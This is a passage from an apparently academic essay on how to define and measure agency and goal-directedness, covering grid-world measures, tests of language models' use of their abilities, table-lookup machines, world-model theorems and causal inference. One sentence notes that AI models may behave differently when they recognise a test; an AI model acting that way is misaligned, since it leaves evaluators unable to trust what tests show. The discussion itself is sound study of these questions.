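MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent must reach a corner while wind sometimes pushes it toward a cliff. As they mixed more random moves into its policy, the score fell toward zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four. Many policies can reach a large target, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The best policy for the enlarged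 target heads for the nearest squares in it, so the agent looked as if it were aiming only for those squares. Even in this small grid, the goal that best predicted the agent's moves was not the one they had optimised its policy for.

The measure has the same problem with contrived goals. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals that concern other variables, such as where the agent ends up. They add that measuring how strongly a language model is directed toward the text it outputs would not be very informative. The measure also does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

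The score also cannot always separate ends from means. If the mouse can affect whether it eats only by being in a certain square, it scores at least as high for being in that square as for eating. Kenton and colleagues can separate the two because they cut a variable off from its effects.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind is objective. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that doesn't both score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely to state the goal, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. A second mouse makes the problem harder, because if one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations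 can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The paper concludes that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

Experiments can answer several of their questions, though. An experimenter can put cheese in the empty grid, swap one piece for another or delay the meal, and see what the mouse does. The questions are a strong objection to scoring a mouse on its record in one setting, but a weaker one to the view that it has a disposition further tests could reveal. Still, there are always more questions to ask, so someone has to decide when the description of the goal is precise enough.

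### Tests of language models

A low score can mean that a system lacks ability, not that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Their score is

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R* is what the model could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate R* by testing each part of the task separately.

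In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Choosing two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but the towers it builds average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures less accurately, and could average only 16 cm, would score 1 if its towers averaged 16 cm.

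Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, so averaging several readings was more accurate than relying on one. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm high, comparing single readings identifies the taller one about two times in three, while averaging nine readings of each does so about nine times in ten.

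Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but most models fell short on at least some tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which arrangement to build. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed far below its estimated ability.

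The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just the tasks. Those models are now old, so their scores are little guide to current ones. The method depends on models trying harder at small tasks than at large ones. If a model were equally careless at both, Everitt and colleagues would underestimate its ability, and it could score 1. They also acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that takes few readings may care little about the tower, or it may care about both the tower and brevity, and the score does not distinguish the two.

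Some of the tasks resemble disturbance tests. In one, the experimenters replaced 20 per cent of a model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. In another, they made a tower of blocks collapse and checked whether the model rebuilt it. None of the tasks made a lasting change to the effects of the model's actions, so none was a changed-effect test.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a changed-effect test. In its experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door and a key were added, the model fetched the key, opened the door and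 reached the goal in all 100 runs.

After the door was removed, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed a useless key. The model picked up this key in 67 per cent of runs.

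The model's behaviour therefore mostly, but not completely, adapted to the key's new effect. The model may have some desire for keys themselves, or it may have learned from text about games and puzzles that keys tend to be useful, and move toward them out of something like habit. An experimenter could make the key harmful, for example by having it close off the goal, and give the model enough experience to learn this. If the model stopped collecting keys, a desire for keys themselves would become less likely, though a weak desire that gave way to the main goal would also fit the result. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests are not enough, and they also examined the model's internal activity.

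## Can looking inside a system settle what it would do?

Two systems can respond alike in every situation and still work differently inside, and that difference might matter to whether each one is an agent. Even if it doesn't, a system's inner workings might show what it would do in conditions nobody has tried.

### Block's table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. English has finitely many words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Programmers list all the conversations in which the machine's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next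 line.

Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, even for remarks that no judge will ever make, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

Block wasn't writing about agency, but a toy mouse can be built on the same plan. On each run, the toy goes left or right and records whether it found cheese. After n runs, it has one of 2^n possible records of success and failure, and the builder has listed each record in a table with a sensible next choice. The toy keeps going right while it finds cheese there and switches to the left after enough failures. A table for 30 runs needs 2^30 − 1 entries, a little over a billion.

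The definition by Kenton and colleagues seems to count this toy as an agent. If an experimenter moves the cheese permanently, the toy's later choices follow it. If the experimenter carries the toy to a random square each time, it finds cheese half the time wherever the cheese usually is, so its choices no longer depend on the cheese's location. The toy passes both tests that a live mouse passes. The table is also inside the toy, so Lewis's requirement of an intrinsic basis does not exclude the toy.

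One reply is to give the credit to the builder. Block says that if his talking machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. But he contrasts the machine with a two-way radio, where the person who thinks up the answers hears the questions, which the machine's programmers never do. The toy differs in a similar way from the greenhouse controller whose remote operator sends it better rules, because nobody outside the toy needs to learn that the cheese has moved. Block adds that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to credit.

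Another reply requires agents to change their own rules. *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes how it transforms inputs. The toy would not qualify because, although it remembers its record, it always consults the same table. But a learning program also follows fixed instructions for updating its parameters. If we count those parameters as memory rather than as part of its rules, the program does not qualify either, so the verdict depends on how we classify them.

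McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table is as mindless as it looks. Someone could produce it automatically from a working computational model of a mind, much as programmers replace a slow calculation with stored answers. McDermott argues that we should attribute to the table whatever mental states we would attribute to the original program. For the toy mouse, one could run a learning program through all billion records and write down its choices in a table. It would be odd to say that the program would adapt but that the table, which makes the same choices, would not.

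The simplest option under a would-adapt definition is to count the toy as an agent. The definition concerns whether a policy changes to suit new effects, and the toy's policy does until the table runs out. Counting the toy as an agent leaves open whether it thinks.

The example also matters less in practice than in principle. Block estimated that an hour's talk would require about 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, but said his argument needs only a logically possible machine. McDermott calculates that a judge restricted to 500 characters of more or less ordinary words could type about 10^367 different opening remarks, while the observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10^185 in the smallest units physicists use. A real system that copes with so many situations cannot store a separate answer to each. Dennett suggested adding to the definition of intelligence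 a requirement that the system avoid explosive growth in its search. Block pointed out that this concedes his main claim, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system.

### Predicting untried conditions

We can know that a wine glass is fragile without dropping it. In most metals, layers of atoms can slide past one another, which blunts a growing crack. The atoms in glass cannot easily do this, so a blow can drive a tiny surface flaw through the glass. This structure explains why other glasses broke, and finding it in an unbroken glass is good evidence of how that glass would respond to a blow.

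A program can support the same kind of prediction. Two greenhouse controllers might always have behaved alike, opening a vent whenever the air gets too hot. One has a fixed instruction to do so. The other stores an estimate, e, of how many degrees opening the vent adds to the temperature, and opens it only while e is negative. After each opening, it moves e a quarter of the way toward the change it has just measured. Opening the vent has always cooled the greenhouse by 2 degrees, so e is −2. If opening it began to warm the greenhouse by 2 degrees, e would rise to −1, then −0.25, then 0.31, and the controller would stop opening the vent after those three attempts. An engineer can work this out from the program without actually reversing the vent's effect.

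Reading the program also shows that once the controller stops opening the vent, it gets no new measurements, and e stays at 0.31. If the vent went back to cooling the greenhouse, the controller would not detect the change, just as the entrant who wrongly expects a price war never opens a shop and so never learns of the mistake. The changed-effect test would miss this. Similarly, reading the toy mouse's table would show that the table runs out after 30 runs, which an experimenter who stopped at 20 could not know.

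The prediction depends on the engineer having seen everything relevant. It could be wrong because of a faulty thermometer or a fink, such as a separate device that would overwrite the program during a reversal. An actual test might reveal either problem. But AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so inspection can provide evidence that tests don't.

Trained neural networks are harder to interpret because nobody wrote their rules. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses an experiment on a model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity and altered it. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation, but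 not that it would learn new rules if the rules of Othello changed.

### What must be recoverable from an adaptive system?

In their main result, Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent would respond well to a large range of changes, one could recover a causal model of its surroundings from its policies.

In these tasks, an agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, whose value depends on the environment. The decision must not change the features of the environment that affect its value, and the best policy must depend on the state of the environment. The range of changes includes every *local intervention*, which fixes a variable's value or transforms it without regard to the other variables, and every mixture in which chance determines which of these interventions happens. The agent knows which change has occurred and must choose a policy without further practice.

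If the agent chooses the best policy after every such change, then for almost all tasks of this kind its policies determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the outcome's value. If its regret is always at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in this model are at most proportional to δ, though the model may omit weak causal links.

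We can illustrate the method with a mouse that always picks the side more likely to have the cheese. Suppose the cheese is on the right with unknown probability q. We tell the mouse that we'll move the cheese to the left with probability m and otherwise not move it. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q, so as m increases, the mouse should switch to the left when that probability falls to one half. If it switches at m = 4/9, q must be 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9. A mouse with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between m = 0.42 and m = 0.47, and from the same calculation we would estimate q to be between 0.86 and 0.95.

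With more variables, the switching points also show which variables cause which. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. If the treatment lowers a fever without affecting the infection, the doctor should keep treating the infection. To do so, the doctor has to know that infections cause fevers and not the reverse.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the surroundings. Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of at most n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at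 least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. One can then recover from its policy the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for goals with up to 101 subgoals and 0.020 for goals with up to 1,001.

The method gives the agent either-or goals. On the ice, a mouse's goal could be to either press a left-hand button and then land where it chose at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a right-hand button and then land there more than k times. It should press the right-hand button when k is small and the left-hand one when k is large. If it switches at about k = 75, it lands where it chooses about three-quarters of the time.

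Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the probabilities from even a perfect policy for those goals.

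*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose at random. For the random agents, δ must be less than one half, as the two buttons show. The best possible chances of the two outcomes add up to 1, so a mouse that tosses a coin to choose a button, and then does its best, succeeds half the time. That is at least half the best possible chance, yet its choice of button gives no information about the ice.

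Only the 2024 theorem is directly about adapting to a changed environment. The 2025 theorem is about agents that can take on new goals, which MacDermott and colleagues call retargetable, and it assumes the environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### From a model back to a disposition

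Neither theorem lets an inspector skip the tests, because to apply one we must already know that the system would do well across the whole range of changes or goals, which is what we are trying to find out. "Model" also has a weak sense here. A table with the entry "go right if m is below 4/9, otherwise left" contains the fact that q is 0.9, because we can calculate it from the entry, though nothing in the table performs that calculation. Block's machine would also pass the tests if its table were large enough. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

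The reverse inference, from a model to a disposition, is weaker. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy after any of the changes they consider, but a system can contain such a model without using it to choose actions. A greenhouse controller might contain a perfect simulation of the greenhouse and use it only to draw graphs for the owner, while a fixed rule runs the vent. Even a system that does use its model to choose actions may fail to detect that the effects of those actions have changed, or may plan badly. Richens and colleagues mention bad planning as a reason their method can miss knowledge that an agent has.

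An inspector therefore has to check the links between the model and the action. In the controller that stores an estimate, one can test whether the estimate guides the action by changing e from −2 to 2 and seeing whether the vent stays shut in hot weather. One can test whether the controller learns by feeding it false temperature readings and seeing whether e changes. Positive results on both tests would be strong evidence that the controller would adapt, even if the vent had never warmed the greenhouse. Both tests are also interventions, but on the controller's parts instead of the greenhouse.

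### Assigning beliefs to internal states

We can naturally describe e as the controller's belief about the vent. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when such a description is legitimate. They define an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state a belief about something hidden, expressed as a set of probabilities. The map must be consistent, meaning that when an input moves the system into a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and the new input.

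Suppose a mouse's brain contains a counter that goes up by one when cheese appears on the right and down by one when it appears on the left. An observer assumes that the cheese appears on one side two times in three, and that the mouse doesn't know which side. By Bayes' rule, each appearance on the right doubles the odds that the right is the more likely side. The observer can therefore interpret a count of 3 as the belief that these odds are 8 to 1. If the counter jammed at 3, this interpretation would fail, because another appearance on the right should raise the odds to 16 to 1, but the count would still be 3.

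A second observer supposes that the cheese appears on its favoured side three times in four. Each appearance on the right then triples the odds that the right is favoured, so a count of 3 means odds of 27 to 1. This map is just as consistent as the first. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor conclude that a system's internal dynamics rule out some interpretations but cannot single out a correct one, though a designer's intention or an evolutionary history might do so. The beliefs assigned to the system also need not be true, since consistency depends only on what happens inside it.

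Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of acting well without seeing the full state of the world. A system fits such a problem if it has a consistent interpretation map and always takes the best action given the beliefs the map assigns to it. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation. If the mouse goes right whenever its count is above zero, one observer can say that it wants cheese, and another can say that a signal on the right means a cat is on the left, and that the mouse wants to avoid the cat. The mouse's behaviour does not determine which interpretation is right, as with the goals that fit any deterministic policy, and here its internal states do not either.

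The observers can still agree about what the mouse would do. If its count is 3 and the next four signals come from the left, the count falls to −1 and the mouse goes left under both accounts. Inspection can therefore settle what the mouse would do without settling what it believes or wants.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of that system. Their proof covered only some regulators, and a regulator could count as a model in a trivial sense. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, including one that senses only part of its environment, but the model in their version is part of an observer's interpretation of the regulator.

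The observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of internal and external states that count as success. The system is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a *regulating set*, which the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. According to the theorem, an observer can interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently, and as always believing its goal is satisfied. The beliefs cover only which states are possible, not how probable they are.

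A thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 or below, switches it off at 22 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. In normal operation, the heater is on at 19, 20 and 21 degrees and off at 22, 21 and 20. These six combinations form a regulating set, so an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. But the room would also stay within the limits if it started at 24 degrees with the heater on. If the observer chooses the largest regulating set instead, "on" means that the room is anywhere from 19 to 24 degrees, even though the thermostat is the same.

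The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has one internal state and so one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call that interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They acknowledge that the observer chooses which system to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it.

This kind of model is no evidence that a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, because the theorem requires success in only one environment. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would keep the heater on as the temperature fell from 19 degrees to 18 and then 17. The observer's map would still assign the thermostat the belief that the room was at 19, 20 or 21.

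## Does testing the disposition require an observer?

Two observers can interpret the same thermostat differently and still agree about what it would do. People who claim that agency needs an observer may mean that nothing has the would-adapt disposition until somebody observes or interprets it. They may mean only that nobody can have evidence of the disposition unless someone intervenes. Or they may mean that "it would adapt if its actions had different effects" is incomplete until someone chooses the variables and the relevant changes. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

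### Does the disposition exist when nobody is looking?

The best reason to think that testing the disposition requires an observer is that a thing may have no definite parts or boundary until someone describes it. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. They call their account perspectival. An atom can be an agent if we regard it as a composition of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing, because a thing without parts has nothing to build a model with. If there were no facts about the atom beyond such descriptions, whether it was an agent would depend on how we described it.

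But a description can identify facts without creating them. Suppose everyone forgets about the greenhouse whose controller stores an estimate of its vent's effect. If opening the vent began to warm the air, the controller would still stop opening it. Barzegar and colleagues treat the question of which systems meet their definition as empirical.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, add a regress argument. If an agent is a distinct individual only because an observer separates it from its surroundings, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that living things have their own identity, while artifacts get theirs from people. Allowing observers that are not agents, such as cameras, would stop the regress, but it is hard to see how a camera's presence could turn something into an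 agent. The argument shows that if any agents exist, some of them don't owe their agency to an observer, but it doesn't show which ones.

### One system, one history

To find out whether a mouse would adapt, we want to compare what it does when the cheese moves with what it does when the cheese stays put. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explains why nobody can make this comparison directly. For a unit u, such as one person or one mouse, let Yₜ(u) be its response to a treatment t and Y_c(u) its response to the alternative c. The effect of the treatment on u is Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u). At any one time u receives only t or c, so we can observe only one of the two responses. Holland calls this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*.

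If a child spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme, we'll never see how the same child would have done that year on the standard one. Even when we flick a light switch and watch the light come on, we are assuming that the light would otherwise have stayed off. If it had been flickering by itself all evening, we would learn little from one flick.

One way around the problem is to try c and then t on the same unit. This requires what Holland calls *temporal stability*, meaning that the response to c would be the same whenever we tried it, and *causal transience*, meaning that trying c first does not affect the response to t. Causal transience is an awkward assumption here because a disposition to learn is a disposition to be changed by experience, so each test slightly changes the mouse being tested. A hundred runs with the cheese on the right may leave it with a habit of going right,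 and after several reversals it may come to expect more.

Another way is to give t to one copy and c to another. This assumes that the two would respond alike to the same treatment, which *4.30 Summary*, a page of online notes on causal inference, calls unit homogeneity. Mice from one litter meet this condition only roughly, but two copies of a program with the same memory, inputs and random numbers can meet it almost perfectly. If Lewis is right that duplicates share their dispositions, what one copy does is excellent evidence about the other. If Hájek is right that surroundings also matter, the experimenter has to copy those too.

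Researchers can also divide many mice into two groups at random, move the cheese to the left for one group, and compare the averages. Suppose 60 per cent of the mice go left when the cheese moves and 20 per cent go left when it stays on the right, an average effect of 40 percentage points. If every mouse that would have gone left anyway still does so, the move causes 40 per cent of the mice to go left. But if those mice would all go right after the move, it causes 60 per cent to go left and 20 per cent to go right, and the averages are the same. Without further assumptions, researchers can conclude only that between 40 and 60 per cent of the mice would switch from right to left, and they cannot identify which ones.

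Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, work out which counterfactual probabilities one can infer from experiments, given a causal diagram. Many can be inferred, but in one of their examples, no experiment can determine what share of the people who received a treatment and died would have lived without it. The claim "This mouse went right, but it would have gone left if the cheese had moved" has the same form.

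*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) addresses the related question of which counterfactuals physical operations can sample. This depends partly on whether the system has an interface through which one part gets information about another. If a cable carries a thermometer's reading to a greenhouse controller, an engineer can send the controller a false high reading while the air stays cool. This separates the controller's response to the reading from the other effects of heat, but the controller still gives only one response at a time.

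Finally, one can calculate the missing response from a model, as an engineer does who reads the controller's program.

| Method | What replaces the missing response | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | The same system at another time | Neither the passage of time nor the earlier trial matters |
| Copies | Another system | The two would respond alike |
| Random groups | The average of other systems | The groups are comparable, and an average answers the question |
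| Model | A calculation | The model is still correct in the untried condition |

Holland calls the assumptions behind such methods untestable. Careful work can persuade a scientist that equipment would have behaved today as it did yesterday, but cannot make this certain. This uncertainty limits what anyone can know about the mouse, but is no reason to doubt that the mouse has the disposition.

### Changes that nobody makes

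Holland does not require a person to do the manipulating, despite the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which *4.32 Causes*, another page of the same notes, attributes to him and the statistician Donald Rubin. He requires only that each unit could have received either treatment, and he allows for studies in which factors outside the experimenter's control determine which one it gets. For example, a cold night could make a floor icy without any action by an experimenter.

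The case for an experimenter is that conditions in nature seldom change one at a time. A night cold enough to freeze the floor also chills the mouse, so if the mouse then takes a different route, it may have adapted to the ice or it may be looking for somewhere warm. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can ice the floor while keeping the mouse warm.

Isolated changes do sometimes occur naturally, though, and *Causal Discovery from Changes* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how to learn from them. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, and people carry umbrellas on 90 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry ones. Then 69 per cent of umbrella days are wet. In a rainier season, with rain on half of all days, people carry umbrellas at the same rates on wet and dry days, but now 90 per cent of umbrella days are wet. The change of season has altered the chance of rain given an umbrella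 but not the chance of an umbrella given rain. This indicates, without anyone intervening, that rain causes people to carry umbrellas and not the reverse.

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) proves that this reasoning works for two variables if only one of the two mechanisms changes and no coincidence hides the effect. Adaptive systems can violate the first condition, because when a mouse adapts to ice, both the ice's mechanism and the mouse's policy change. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) warns that if changes in several mechanisms are related, the data can look as if some unobserved quantity were influencing all of them, and methods that assume a fixed causal model may fail. The record alone may not show whether the mouse adapted to the ice or winter changed both.

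Tian and Pearl rely on outside knowledge, such as historical records, that a change was local. If a pipe bursts in July and makes one corridor slippery, and only the mice in that corridor change their routes, adaptation is the natural explanation. Someone drawing this conclusion needs to know that the pipe burst but doesn't need to have caused it.

A system can do some of an experimenter's work by exploring. A mouse that goes left at random on one run in ten finds out what going left leads to, much as an experimenter would by assigning the choice at random. But exploring changes only the mouse's actions, and a changed-effect test has to change what those actions lead to. A mouse could explore an unchanging room for a year without showing what it would do if the room changed. A system can run a changed-effect test on itself by moving somewhere its actions have different effects, as a firm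 does when it opens a branch in a town where customers care more about price. If the firm also records how its pricing changes, it can learn about its own disposition without an outside experimenter.

### Adapted or replaced?

All these comparisons assume that whatever responds to the change is still the thing we were asking about. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, describe two cases that challenge this assumption. The bacterium *E. coli* suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises, because warmth in its usual surroundings signals that oxygen will run out. When experimenters reversed that relation, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. In the other case, a line of fruit flies kept in darkness for 1,400 generations had a reduced visual system and mutations that disabled genes for light receptors. Horibe and Suzuki treat both as signs of adaptive plasticity.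 But evolution replaces some individuals with the descendants of others, so the lineages could adapt even if no single bacterium or fly did.

An individual's identity can't depend on keeping the same material. In the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that all follow one simple rule, a small pattern called a *glider* travels across the grid. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that after several steps the glider occupies none of the cells it started in, yet we call it the same glider. Living cells also exchange their molecules while remaining the same cells.

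Biehl therefore represents an *entity* as a pattern spread over space and time, from its beginning to its end. Such a pattern already includes everything the entity did, so strictly speaking the entity could not have done anything else. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, avoid this problem by looking for a counterpart in another possible *trajectory*, meaning a complete alternative history of the universe. An entity acts at time t if some other possible trajectory contains an entity that occupies the same places at t, has the same surroundings at t, and differs from the first entity one step later.

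Biehl and Polani define actions as events that no observer in the surroundings could predict, without having to define an observer. Suppose that in two possible histories a mouse sits in the same spot at noon and everything outside it is identical, but its brain is in a hungry state in one history and a sleepy state in the other. A moment later, the mouse has stood up in only one of them. By this definition, it has acted in both, because anyone watching would have been in the same state at noon in both histories and could not have predicted which would happen.

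In the simplest version, one variable, M, describes the agent and another, E, describes its environment. Actions are possible exactly when H(M_{t+1} | E_t) is above zero. This is the uncertainty about the agent's next state when we know the current state of its environment. It is 1 bit if standing up and staying down are equally likely, and 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

Biehl and Polani's definition of action does not yet capture the would-adapt disposition, because it keeps the surroundings the same and varies the entity, while a changed-effect test keeps the entity the same and varies the surroundings. Purely random events would also count as actions, and Biehl and Polani leave it to the choice of entities, or to a future definition of goals, to exclude them. Their definition of perception comes closer. It considers all the entities that share one past up to time t,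 and distinguishes the differences in their surroundings that would lead to different futures. We could likewise say that a mouse would adapt if two histories are the same until the cheese moves in one of them, and the mouse later goes left in that history and right in the other. We can call it the same mouse in both histories because they share a past.

Biehl acknowledges that nobody can visit the other history, and instead uses two identical aquariums with a different fish in each. The laws of physics are the same in both, so either fish could presumably have been where the other one is. This is the method of copies again, and it still assumes that the copies are alike in the ways that matter.

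We also need to know which patterns are entities after the histories divide. Biehl calls this the *problem of identity*. If any pattern counted, half a glider and a distant block would together be an entity, and so would a discarded greenhouse controller and its replacement. Biehl proposes that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Suppose two parts each occur with probability 0.1. If they occur together with probability 0.08, the ratio 0.08 / (0.1 × 0.1) is 8, which passes the test because it is above 1. If they are independent, as a monkey's leg and a piece of tree trunk nearly are, they occur together with probability 0.01, so the ratio is 1 and they fail. A larger pattern has to pass however we divide it. Soap bubbles pass easily because half a bubble hardly ever exists without the other half, but Biehl does not think they are agents.

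The proposal is a precise way to pick out individuals, but it probably can't tell adaptation from replacement. Owners tend to replace broken controllers, so an old controller on the wall makes it more probable that a new one will be there later, and the two together may well count as one individual. The proposal also needs probabilities. Nothing in the Game of Life is random, so a pattern's probability depends entirely on the probability a modeller assigns to each starting grid.

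Lewis requires a disposition's basis to last through the test, and extending that requirement is more useful for the would-adapt disposition. A system has adapted if whatever enabled it to learn survived the change and produced the new policy, as in the mouse. If the old bacteria died out and others took over, something other than the old bacteria adapted.

### Different in what way?

Even with the individual settled, the condition "if its actions had different effects" leaves a lot unspecified. *Constructor Theory* (2012) recalls Quine's puzzle about what Caesar would have done if he had been in charge in the Korean War. One can argue that he would have used nuclear weapons or that he would have used catapults. The question has no answer until someone decides how much of Caesar and how much of the war to keep. Likewise, nobody can say whether the mouse would adapt without knowing which effects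 change, by how much and for how long. This is the best argument that the definition is incomplete until somebody makes those choices.

One reply is that there are facts about how the mouse would respond to every possible change, whether or not anyone asks about them. Perhaps it would adapt if the cheese moved once a month but not if it moved every minute. Both facts hold at once, and choosing which changes are relevant decides only which of the mouse's responses we call agency. That seems right, but it means the word "agent" has no definite application until somebody chooses. Barandiaran and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, that some systems themselves determine which changes are relevant.

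### Systems that produce their own boundary

They argue that an agent must be an individual, be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. They apply these conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
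| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system can be the active source of an action without supplying all the energy or controlling every moment of it. A gliding bird, for example, gets most of its energy from the wind. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in much the same way in mid-air, but the diver's own muscles brought about the change from standing on rock to falling through air. Barandiaran and colleagues call such a change a *modulation* of the coupling between system and environment.

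A network of processes sets the boundary between a system and its environment. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. In a simple cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. Sugar from outside feeds the reactions but does not depend on them, so the sugar supply belongs to the environment. The cell's norms come from the same network, since some conditions keep it going and others destroy it. These norms differ from the laws of nature, which a planet cannot fail to follow, because a cell can fail to keep itself going. A system is an agent if it modulates its coupling with its environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes.

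The account based on self-maintenance is the strongest case that agency does not depend on an observer. It gives a reason to draw the agent's boundary in one place, and it implies which changes matter. If a bacterium's food became poisonous, that would be a relevant change even if no biologist had listed it. The account also helps determine whether an individual is still the same one, because the individual lasts as long as the self-maintaining network does. Barzegar and colleagues object that the account still relies on norms and so is hardly naturalised. The objection seems unfair, since the norms come from the conditions under which the network survives.

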